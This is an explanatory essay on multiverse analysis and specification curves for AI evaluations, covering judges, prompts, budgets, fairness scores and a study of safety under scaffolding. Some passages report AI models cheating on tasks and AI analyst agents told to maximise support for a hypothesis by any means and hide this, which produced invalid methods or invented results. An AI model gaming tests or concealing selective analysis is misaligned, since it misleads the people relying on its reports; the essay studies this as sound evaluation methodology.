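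Scoring rules that would give conflicting results however much data was collected usually measure different things. Examples are the share of harmful answers and their average severity, or exact match and the number of wrong steps. Likewise, one ARC-AGI-3 harness measures how Astra performs with its developer's own settings, and the other measures how it compares with other models through a shared interface. Their scores need separate labels, as do Anthropic's results with and without a system prompt.

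Cheating is harder to classify. Counting it as success measures how often a model passes by any means, while counting it as failure measures how often it passes within the rules. But people often want to know how well the model would do if it couldn't cheat. Counting runs with cheating as failures gives one estimate of that, and discarding those runs gives another. Researchers can test both estimates by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

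Rules can also disagree because one of them is faulty, as when a grading program rejects correct answers for their format. More data will only make the wrong score more precise. It helps to write down the decision each score should inform. If nobody would use the score for that decision after learning how the rule produced it, the researchers should fix the rule instead of reporting its score as an alternative.

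The wording of the claim has to match the scoring rule. In the opening example, "model A gives harmful answers more often" and "model B's answers are more harmful on average" are both true, while "model B is safer" depends on an unstated weighting. Publishing the individual grades lets readers apply their own weighting. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore Google's LaMDA models because BIG-Bench had made the models' outputs available, but could not do the same for several other models with claimed emergent abilities.

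## Choosing which alternatives to run together

Researchers often check a result by changing one choice, changing it back, and then changing another. Suppose model A gives fewer harmful answers than model B, and the researchers want to know whether that depends on the prompt or the judge. The table shows invented numbers for A's lead, in percentage points.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 3 |
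| Prompt 2 | 3 | −4 |

If the researchers start from prompt 1 and judge 1 and change one thing at a time, they see leads of 5, 3 and 3, and A looks safely ahead. If they change both, A falls 4 points behind. Each change alone reduces A's lead by 2 points, so both together would leave a lead of 1 if their effects added up. The 5-point gap between that expected lead and the actual result is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other. This could happen if prompt 2 makes model A write longer answers and judge 2 gives low scores to long answers.

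With ten choices of two options each, one-at-a-time checks cover only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Readers may not see even those 11 results. Social scientists often mention their checks in what *The Many Worlds of Analysis* calls "robustness footnotes", where they name a few other models and report that these gave the same results.

### Building the list

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis, which runs all the reasonable combinations of choices. They reanalysed two studies in which Durante and colleagues had reported that women's religiosity and politics varied with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. To test this, a researcher has to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain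 dates. For example, a woman who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" could reasonably go in either group or in neither.

For the first study, of 275 women, these decisions gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. removed 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that estimated a woman's next period from her calculated cycle length but excluded women based on the cycle length they reported. Durante and colleagues had found an effect on religiosity with p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 remaining combinations gave p below 0.05. That is 6%, close to the 5% expected on average if there were no effect.

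The second study, of 502 women, had 210 consistent combinations of choices. For four of its five outcomes, between 42% and 57% of the combinations gave significant results. Here the choices interacted. Under two of the three ways of classifying relationships, the effect on religiosity was usually significant with Durante's definition of fertile days, but usually not with one of the alternative definitions.

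The same procedure works for an AI evaluation:

1. List every decision between the raw material and the reported number. In their work on fairness, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, point out that some decisions are easy to miss because people make them by habit or don't notice that they are decisions.
2. List the defensible options for each decision. Steegen et al. took theirs from Durante's earlier papers where they could, which made it hard to call them unreasonable. An evaluator can take prompt templates and judges from published evaluations in the same way.
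3. Strike out impossible combinations. A rule that averages severity ratings can't use a judge that answers only yes or no.
4. Fix the list, and the treatment of failed runs, before seeing any results.

Preregistering an analysis, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, stops researchers from choosing the analysis by its result. But as Steegen et al. point out, a preregistered analysis is still only one combination of choices, and nobody learns what the others would have given. Researchers can instead preregister the whole list of alternatives.

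A multiverse can also show which measurement to improve. Steegen et al. calculate that a clearer question about relationships would have cut the combinations from 120 to 40 in the first study and from 210 to 70 in the second. Similarly, a rule for borderline cases such as copyright could reduce disagreement between judges in a safety test.

### Which options belong together

Including worse alternatives alongside better ones can hide a real effect. If researchers make five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 combinations uses the better option throughout. An average over all 32 therefore mostly reflects combinations with at least one worse option. To avoid this, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask whether two options measure the same thing equally well and estimate the same effect with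 similar precision. The table applies these criteria to AI evaluation.

| Standing of the options | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Two layouts of the same question | Run both in one multiverse |
| Not equivalent, one is better | A judge checked against human labels, and one known to misread refusals | Keep the better one |
| Not equivalent, they answer different questions | With and without a product's system prompt | Run a separate multiverse for each |
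| Uncertain | Two judge wordings that nobody has checked against human labels | Explore each separately and look for evidence that would settle it |

The paper uses simulated data on 300 people to show how running many alternatives together can hide a real effect. In the simulation, inflammation raises depression with a direct effect of 0.20 standard deviations. Combining 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the specifications were significant, so a researcher might conclude that inflammation has no effect on depression.

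Much of the trouble came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Someone with high inflammation who is no more tired than other people is probably less depressed, so comparing people with equal fatigue creates a spurious negative correlation that offsets the real positive one. Del Giudice and Gangestad applied their test and kept two measures of inflammation and three outlier rules. They then ran these six specifications with and without controlling for fatigue, as if they were unsure what caused it. The six estimates without the control were all significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, short of 0.20 because the measures were imperfect. Controlling for fatigue moved the estimates to between −0.04 and 0.01.

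The demonstration is persuasive against averaging the results, but less so against running a wide grid. A plot of all 1,216 results showed that estimates tended to be negative with fatigue and positive without it, so a researcher who grouped the results by analysis choice would have found the problem. Del Giudice and Gangestad also knew which answer was right because they had written the simulation. With real data, a researcher would have had two conflicting sets of results and needed more evidence to choose between them. This is probably common, since Short et al. (2026) say in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.

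The test also gives researchers back some freedom to choose their results, because someone who dislikes a result can call the specification behind it inferior. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must justify each exclusion with evidence or theory. Deciding on exclusions before seeing results also guards against this, especially for prompts. If researchers drop a prompt layout because its score looks odd, they remove the sensitivity they set out to measure.

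### What 600 specifications cost

Five training seeds, 10 prompts, 3 judges and 4 scoring rules make 600 specifications, which together require only 5 training runs, 50 rounds of answers and 150 rounds of grading. Each of the five trained models answers the test once under each prompt, and each judge grades every round of answers. A script then applies the four scoring rules to the stored grades, which takes almost no compute.

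Suppose one training run costs $200, one round of answers $2 and one round of grading $4. The 600 specifications then cost $1,700 in total, with $1,000 for training, $100 for answers and $600 for grading. Repeating the training, answers and grading for each specification would cost $123,600. Adding a scoring rule is practically free, while another prompt costs $70, another judge $200 and another training seed $340. Grading every round twice to measure test-retest disagreement would add $600.

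Researchers can try every option when the list is short and the options come late in the process. This is usually true of scoring rules, thresholds and the treatment of unreadable answers, and it may be true of judges if only a few are defensible. Researchers have to sample seeds and prompt wordings because no complete list of them exists. They also have to sample values for learning rate and temperature, which can take any value in a range.

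If the full grid is still too expensive, researchers can run part of it. *Multicurious* allows either all plausible combinations or a sample of them. A random 60 of the 600 specifications would estimate the share in which model A leads to within about 10 percentage points. But this sample would almost certainly include all five trained models, and on average it would need 36 of the 50 rounds of answers and 52 of the 150 rounds of grading, so the cost would fall only from $1,700 to about $1,280. It is usually better to use fewer seeds or prompts and run every later option on them.

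### Dividing the budget

Let *s_t*, *s_p* and *s_j* be the standard deviations that training seeds, prompts and judges each contribute to a score. If researchers run every combination of *S* seeds, *P* prompts and *J* judges, and the three effects simply add up, the variance of the average is

*s_t*²/*S* + *s_p*²/*P* + *s_j*²/*J*

Adding more seeds, prompts or judges shrinks only the corresponding term of the variance. The table uses invented standard deviations of 4 points for seeds, 6 for prompts and 5 for judges, and the same prices as before. Uncertainty is the square root of the variance.

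| Seeds | Prompts | Judges | Uncertainty (pp) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | $1,030 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.6 | $810 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 3.9 | $1,700 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 3.7 | $1,260 |

With one prompt and one judge, even an unlimited number of seeds would leave 7.8 points of uncertainty. Moving money from seeds to prompts and judges reduces the uncertainty by almost half and costs less. The best way to divide the budget depends on how much scores actually vary across seeds, prompts and judges, which researchers can estimate from a small pilot. When comparing two models, they should use the spread of the difference between the models' scores.

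The formula leaves out interactions and the choice of test questions, so the true uncertainty is larger. Suppose the interaction between prompts and judges has a standard deviation of 4 points. Its variance of 16 is divided by the number of prompt–judge pairs. With five prompts and three judges, including the interaction raises the uncertainty only from 4.6 to 4.7 points. With one prompt and one judge, it raises the uncertainty from 8.0 to 9.0 points.

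Dividing by *J* also assumes that the judges are independent draws from a larger group that the researcher wants to generalise to. Judges often don't fit this description:

- Three models from one developer may share the same blind spot. If all three mistake fiction for real instructions, averaging them leaves that error in place.
- Two judges may apply different definitions of harm, as some did for financial advice, and their average represents neither definition.
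- A benchmark's rules may name its judges. If the claim is only about scores from those judges, there is no larger group, and the *s_j* term drops out.
- One judge may be known to be less accurate. It should be left out, or corrected using human labels.

In the first two cases, the formula makes the average look more certain than it is, and a separate result for each judge is more useful to readers.

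### Modelling a space too large to search

Hyperparameters can create far more combinations than anyone can train. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) trained networks at a limited number of settings and used a Gaussian process to predict the results at the rest. This statistical model bases its predictions on results at nearby settings, and it is less certain about settings far from any that were tested. They began with a batch of settings spread across the whole space and fitted the model. They then chose the next batch to reduce the model's total uncertainty as much as possible, and repeated the process.

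Hyperparameter tuning usually concentrates on the settings that have scored best so far. In a small example by Bell and colleagues with two hyperparameters, such a search seemed to find one good region. When they spread the tests out, they found that this region was part of a long plateau where many pairs of settings worked equally well.

Bell and colleagues' first case study compared optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Wilson and colleagues had reported that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum beat adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Others had found that SGD's advantage disappeared when they tuned ε, a small constant in Adam that most people ignore. Bell and colleagues varied ε and the learning rate for one image-recognition network. SGD did better across a broad middle range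 of learning rates, while Adam did better at low rates and perhaps at the highest ones, where the estimates were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the two optimizers, and ε for almost none. They conclude that SGD often beats Adam, but that the choice may matter little if the learning rate is suitable.

SGD and Adam had the same learning rate in each comparison. The same rate produces different step sizes in the two optimizers, so one that suits SGD may be poor for Adam, and vice versa. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's test, many of these specifications compare a reasonable set-up with one that no competent user would keep. Giving each optimizer its own best learning rate would make the comparison more useful for choosing between them.

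In the other case study, Bell and colleagues asked whether networks do worse on new images when trained with large batches. They varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192 examples, along with the learning rate, the type of network and the dataset. On their own, learning rate and batch size accounted for only about 3% and 2% of the variation in accuracy. With interactions included, they accounted for 19% and 15%. A researcher who changed one at a time could easily have decided that neither mattered. On two datasets, accuracy held steady as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, and Bell and colleagues found no consistent loss of accuracy from large batches once they took this into account.

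The evidence for the interaction is modest. Bell and colleagues found the results 1.7 times as probable under a model with interactions as under one without, or 2.9 times when they left out a third dataset on which training had failed. Many statisticians treat a ratio below 3 as weak evidence. Bell and colleagues also discarded 124 of the 224 networks because they failed to converge or didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training data, so the conclusion covers only networks that learned the training data almost perfectly. But the pattern is more believable because it appeared in all three types of network. The project took 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost about $775.

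### One model, many fairness scores

Simson and colleagues built their multiverse around a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to give the model people's race and how to group their ages, produced 61,440 combinations. The cutoff for turning a predicted probability into a yes is one of these decisions. It has three options and is applied after training, so 20,480 trained models cover all the combinations.

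They scored fairness with the equalized odds difference. This is the larger of two numbers, the largest gap between racial groups in the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies and the largest gap in the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly labels as insured. A perfectly fair model scores 0 and a completely unfair one scores 1. They also varied how they evaluated each finished model. They compared either all racial groups with one another or only the majority with everyone else, kept or left out small groups, and used either the full population or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles alone, which gave 28 ways to evaluate each model.

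Simson and colleagues found that evaluation choices could give the same model very different fairness scores. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of insured people in the majority, 70% in a large minority and 50% in a small one, and that its other errors are equal across groups. If the score is the largest gap between groups, comparing all three gives 0.30. Merging the two minorities gives 0.12 if the small group is a tenth of their combined population, and leaving out the small group gives 0.10. A company that wanted its model to look fair could report the 0.10, even though the model's predictions are the same in all three cases.

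These scores don't all measure the same thing. Merging the groups hides the people the model serves worst, so 0.12 is a poor substitute for 0.30 for anyone concerned about those people. Reporting all three scores exposes a company that chose the most flattering one, but averaging them would still understate the problem.

### Many analysts, human and artificial

A single team may overlook choices that other people would make. In many-analyst studies, independent teams analyse the same data to answer the same question. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. In a later project by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams studied one question about immigration policy, and their estimates varied widely.

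Such projects can take years to organise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents worked on the referee data, a METR trial of AI assistance for programmers, and an American election survey. Bertran and colleagues told them exactly which quantity to estimate, so that they would not disagree because they had measured different things. The agents chose the rest of the analysis and decided whether the data supported a given hypothesis.

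The experiment used four language models and five personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited every run for invalid methods or invented results, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed.

| Persona | Main instruction | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | None about the hypothesis | 23% |
| Convinced | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
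| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support by any means and keep this out of the report | 57% |

Bertran and colleagues say that conclusions frequently reversed between runs, but they give no overall rate. On the election survey, even runs that passed the audit differed in the direction of the effect they found. The strongly confirmation-seeking agents supported the hypothesis more often than the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. Two runs picked at random from the programming trial, one of each kind, would therefore reach different conclusions at least 66% of the time.

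The agents' prior beliefs affected their results much less than instructions to search did. The sceptical and convinced agents differed only modestly, and the human studies also found little connection between analysts' beliefs and their results. The choice of language model also mattered, especially on the referee and programming data. The audit removed many of the most aggressive analyses and narrowed the gap between personas, but didn't close it. Sonnet carried out the audit, which may have favoured some models. Sonnet's own runs failed least often, at 18%, compared with 48% for Qwen3 Coder, but we can't tell from the audit whether Sonnet did better work or judged its own work more leniently.

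### Letting agents propose the alternatives

Agents can suggest more prompts, judges and scoring rules than a small team would think of, but these results are a reason not to let the same agent propose the alternatives, run them and choose what to report. A user who asks for evidence that a new safety method works gives the agent an instruction much like the confirmation-seeking persona's.

Asking for options before any results exist is safer. Researchers can give several different models a neutral description of the claim and the test, collect their suggestions and remove duplicates. People then decide which options are equivalent, and an ordinary program runs every combination that remains. Researchers should publish the prompts they gave the agents, as Bertran and colleagues recommend, along with the options they rejected.

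The number of agents that suggest an option is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. If 80 out of 100 agents choose the same judge, they may all have learned the same habit from similar training data. Bertran and colleagues warn that agents can share blind spots, and that nobody yet knows how far their choices overlap with those of human analysts. Someone who knows the subject should therefore add options the agents missed.

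Agents can also help find gaps in a published method. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented analysis of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever it left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the missing details mattered little in that case. An evaluator could give agents the methods section of a safety paper and have each one rebuild the test. If the resulting scores differ widely, comparing the agents' choices would show which details the paper needed to state.

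## Reporting the result across all the choices

A researcher who has run every planned specification may have 12 results or several thousand. An average would hide any disagreement between them, and few people would read a table with thousands of rows. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a plot that shows every result with the choices behind it, and a test of whether the whole set could have come from data with no real effect.

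### Drawing and reading the curve

A specification curve plots the results from smallest to largest, left to right, usually with an interval around each. A grid below the plot has one row for each option, such as "judge plays an expert" or "unreadable answers dropped". A mark in the grid shows that the result directly above it used that option.

Zhang tested 12 sets of judge instructions, few enough to show the curve as a table with one row per set. Each row gives GLM-5's rate of harmful answers minus Claude Sonnet's, so a positive number means GLM-5 did worse.

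| GLM-5 minus Sonnet (pp) | Claim by claim | Whole answer | Expert role | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | | ● | ● | 1 |
| −0.2 | | ● | ● | 2 |
| 0.0 | | ● | | 1 |
| 0.2 | | ● | ● | 3 |
| 0.9 | | ● | | 2 |
| 1.2 | | ● | | 3 |
| 2.1 | ● | | ● | 1 |
| 2.4 | ● | | ● | 3 |
| 3.5 | ● | | ● | 2 |
| 3.6 | ● | | | 2 |
| 3.7 | ● | | | 1 |
| 7.2 | ● | | | 3 |

GLM-5 looks worse than Sonnet when the judge checks answers claim by claim, with a rate 3.75 points higher on average. The two are about level when the judge assesses answers whole, with GLM-5's rate only 0.05 points higher. "GLM-5 did worse in nine of 12 specifications" is true but leaves out this difference between grading methods.

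The three wordings are scattered through both halves, because rewording mostly moved the two models' rates together.

DeepSeek V3 gives more harmful answers than MiniMax M2 under all 12 sets of judge instructions. The difference ranges from 12.7 to 37.0 points, with a median of 25.6. It averages 19.9 points with claim-by-claim grading and 29.5 with whole-answer grading. It also varies with wording, averaging 17.7 points for the second wordings and 34.0 for the third. A researcher can therefore report that DeepSeek gives more harmful answers than MiniMax on this test, but can't say how many more without naming the judge's instructions.

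Sorted results always slope upward on the plot, even when they differ only by chance. If 12 independent runs of one specification had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 6.5 points. The marks underneath the plot help distinguish a real pattern from noise, because chance alone would rarely put all six results from one method above all six from the other. Repeating some specifications unchanged, as Yorke did with judges, shows how much of the slope is noise.

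### Testing the whole curve

Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a 2014 paper by Jung and colleagues, which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the names sound less threatening, so people take fewer precautions. Critics published four letters disputing the analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues listed five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, and combined the options into 1,728 specifications. In 1,704 of them, feminine names were associated with more deaths, but only 37 of the results were statistically significant.

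Agreement on the sign in 1,704 of 1,728 specifications sounds like strong evidence. But every specification analyses the same storms, so if a few deadly hurricanes happen to have feminine names, nearly all the results will point the same way. The joint test measures how often that would happen by chance:

1. Compute the curve on the real data. Record the median effect, the share of results with the more common sign, and the share that have that sign and are also significant.
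2. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes. Each storm keeps its damage, date and deaths, but any link between names and deaths is now accidental.
3. Recompute all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and record the same three numbers.
4. Repeat this many times (Simonsohn and colleagues used 500 shuffles). The p-value for each number is the share of shuffled curves that were at least as extreme as the real one.

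Shuffling works when the variable under study was randomly assigned, as in an experiment. For other data, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which also generates the curves expected if there were no effect.

They also tested two claims from an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. The table gives the results, with p-values in brackets.

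| Claim | Median effect | Same sign | Same sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricanes are deadlier | 1.63 more deaths (0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (0.850) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 pp fewer (< 0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (< 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 pp less (0.030) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.162) |

All 90 specifications in the second row agree on the sign, but that agreement alone gives a p-value of only 0.125. This is because about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also produced 90 results with one sign, and Simonsohn and colleagues count exact ties as half. Agreement across all specifications can therefore mean very little if the specifications are similar. The main evidence in this row is the size of the effect.

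The third claim passes on the median but fails on the other two measures, so a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either outcome. It is better to name the measure in advance. HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide to the 2020 version of the method, lists the median and the share of results that are significant in the predicted direction.

The same test can compare two models that answered the same questions. For each question, the researcher tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two models' answers along with all the judges' verdicts on them. The verdicts on an answer have to move together, because swapping them separately would treat the specifications as more independent than they are. The test requires no new answers or grading.

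Zhang's published rates are enough for a rough version of the test. The smallest gap between DeepSeek and MiniMax is 12.7 points, about 51 of the 400 requests. Their two rates in that specification sum to 17.9%, so their verdicts could have differed on at most 72 requests. Swapping 72 pairs at random gives a gap with a standard deviation of √72, about 8.5 requests, so a gap of 51 is six standard deviations from zero. The median gap between GLM-5 and Sonnet is 1.65 points, between six and seven requests. If their verdicts differed on 60 requests, random swapping would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

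To test a training method, researchers have to shuffle the method labels between trained models instead of between answers. With three models per method, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With five models per method, there are 252 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.008. Adding judges or prompts doesn't change these limits.

A small p-value from the joint test shows only that the curve as a whole would be surprising if there were no effect. The effect could still be absent under some specifications, and a flaw shared by all the specifications could have produced the result.

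### Two curves for one safety study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, drew two specification curves for the same experiment, and they disagree about one of its results. The study asked whether a model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that organises several calls to a model into one process. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered benchmark questions directly and through three scaffolds:

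- With ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools, such as a calculator.
- With the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may then revise it.
- With map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and a set of sycophancy questions tests whether it tends to agree with the user's opinions. For the fourth, Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of those left out were 2,000 sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini.

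The table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe or correct answers compared with asking the model directly, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible if its 90% interval lay within 2 points of zero. The combined effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both met this standard. But the multi-agent average includes a large loss on BBQ, offset by gains elsewhere, so "equivalent" is a poor description for readers concerned with bias. Averages over models can mislead in the same way. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8,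 while the average over models barely changed.

The first curve has 18 specifications. It varies the benchmarks (all four, without sycophancy, or without XSTest and OR-Bench), the models (all six, without Opus, or without DeepSeek) and the treatment of unreadable answers (unsafe or dropped). The second, exploratory curve varies nine choices over five models and has 384 specifications. In 74.2% of these, the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety, although the main estimate was a loss of 0.8 points.

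Gringras reports this disagreement without explaining it, but the benchmark results suggest a cause. All 18 specifications in the first curve include BBQ, whose loss outweighs the gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. Without BBQ, the average gain on the other three benchmarks, weighted by the number of answers, is about 2.3 points. A curve in which many specifications drop BBQ or give it less weight would therefore mostly show improvement. The choice of models probably matters less. Leaving out Mistral, which Gringras added after registering the plan, would move the average only from −0.8 to about −0.2.

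The BBQ result also depends on which questions are scored. Some BBQ passages don't contain the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on these ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage does give the answer. The critic has instructions to look for bias, and it may push the model towards "can't tell" even when the answer is plain. Measuring bias only on the ambiguous questions would therefore make the scaffold look helpful, even though it lowers accuracy across all the questions.

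### What a unanimous curve can miss

Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 specifications of the first curve, to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold. The exploratory curve is similar, with a significant reduction in 233 of the 256 specifications that include map-reduce.

But much of the loss seems to come from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. Map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits a question into parts. In a sample of traces, Gringras found option markers in 75 of 150 original questions but in only 8 of the 423 parts that the model answered. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. A company that runs such questions through map-reduce would still get worse answers. The result is weaker evidence about requests that never had options,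 and none of the specifications in the first curve separates the two cases.

Reading the answers revealed another flaw that a curve had not shown. In a side test of commercial agent software, a scoring program searched for a single capital letter and sometimes took the pronoun "I" as the model's answer. The gap between two products was 48 points, and it fell to 15 after Gringras fixed the program. Varying the benchmarks or the models would not have revealed the mistake, because every specification would have used the same faulty program.

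### Changing the format and the classifier

After seeing that map-reduce removed the answer options, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions on five models. The general-knowledge test MMLU served as a comparison.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
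| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, and models looked safer but less knowledgeable on open-ended questions. The format also changed which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led on multiple choice with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led on open-ended questions with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

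These differences measure the effect of changing the whole testing procedure, not just the format. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gain. Gringras had another model check 30 of the open-ended BBQ verdicts and found no leniency, but no person regraded the answers. The fall on MMLU suggests that the judge wasn't lenient everywhere, though the judge used different instructions for each benchmark.

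Gringras also found that scoring could create findings. The registered plan called for a language model judge on XSTest and OR-Bench, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed only modestly (Cohen's κ = 0.35). Restoring the judge changed four of the five exploratory findings that depended on this scoring:

- A 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 3.6-point rise.
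- A 28.6-point fall in a measure of three-way agreement disappeared.
- The share of intermediate answers that seemed to leak harmful information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- A distinction between three types of safety behaviour held up only on clear-cut requests.

The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduces unnecessary refusals, barely changed (15.3 points with the keyword program and 13.7 with the judge). Only the DeepSeek finding changed sign, but the earlier version would also have misled readers about the other three. The judge is the better grader, since it mostly agreed with Opus as a second judge (κ = 0.86). But it agreed less with GPT-5.2 on about 50 answers to these requests (κ = 0.49), so its verdicts aren't fully reliable either.

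### How far to trust the study

Gringras is the study's only author and built most of its software with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without Opus's scores, the map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but is still significant, while the small ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer significant. This check doesn't remove any bias in the prompts or answer-reading rules that Opus helped to write. Gringras acknowledges this and asks for a replication with software built using another model.

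The curves are also smaller than planned. The registration listed 29 choices, about 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 random permutations, but the published curves vary three and nine choices, and the paper reports no joint test. A configuration error limited answers inside scaffolds to half the planned length. The map-reduce loss is probably too large and consistent for these problems to explain, but the multi-agent effect is small enough that any of them could matter.

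The paper emphasises that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. This gap mostly reflects how differently the benchmarks are built, since direct scores range from 33.8% on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ. The 0.5% includes a 7.3-point loss under the map-reduce scaffold, which could matter a great deal to someone who uses it.

### Objections to counting specifications

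The percentage of specifications that show an improvement depends on which ones the researcher listed, so a figure of 74.2% does not mean the scaffold has a 74.2% chance of helping. Suppose the multi-agent scaffold helps in every specification without BBQ and harms in every specification with it. A list with three sets of benchmarks that leave out BBQ and one that includes it would show improvement 75% of the time. With three sets that include BBQ and one that leaves it out, the figure would be 25%, without any change in how the models behave.

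In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about her paper with Julia Rohrer and Andrew Gelman, Jessica Hullman (2026) likewise warns that the relative frequency of results doesn't necessarily indicate which one is correct. Researchers can still report how many specifications gave each result as a description of their list, as long as they also say which choices lead to different results. The joint test doesn't treat specifications as votes, but its p-value isn't the probability that a claim is true either.

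Weak options can also hide a sound result, as in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation. A judge with the same error rates on two models shrinks the measured difference between them. If the true difference is 10 points, the measured difference will be 9 points with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, but 4 points with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.8. With two of the good judges and four of the poor ones, the median is 4 points. Someone who wants a result to look fragile can therefore add poor judges. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argue that people who repeat a study have this kind of freedom too.

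A critic who adds an option should therefore justify it as the original researchers must, with reasons that don't depend on the result. Plotting the choices under the curve also helps, because the results from four poor judges will cluster at the low end, and checking those judges against labelled answers can then show that they grade badly.

Another objection is that the options may measure different things. Hullman and her co-authors say that a multiverse fails as a tool for drawing conclusions when its analyses don't estimate the same quantity. BBQ accuracy and BBQ answers on ambiguous questions are different quantities, and so are agreement with a user's opinion and refusal of a harmful request. Each quantity therefore needs its own curve. Gringras estimated how reliably an average over the four benchmarks separates the models and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the interval ran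 from 0 to 0.88, so the data barely constrain the estimate.

Hullman allows an exception for critique. A list that mixes several meanings of a word like "safety" is a good way to show that people use the word too loosely, but it can't also be used to estimate how safe a model is.

Finally, researchers have to choose which analyses to list, and Hullman sees no reason why people who can't agree on one analysis should find it easier to agree on a whole list. AI agents make the problem more pressing because, as she points out, they can already find the decisions in a published paper and vary them. She worries that people will end up checking results against questionable rules of thumb on a large scale.

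Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists of analyses, but argue that it is harder to get away with selecting a whole family of analyses than a single one. They also argue that a curve can separate real disagreements from arbitrary ones. In the hurricane dispute, critics objected to the choice of storms and to the treatment of property damage. The curve showed that even with the original study's choices on both, changing almost any other decision made the effect non-significant, so readers could judge the claim without settling the dispute.

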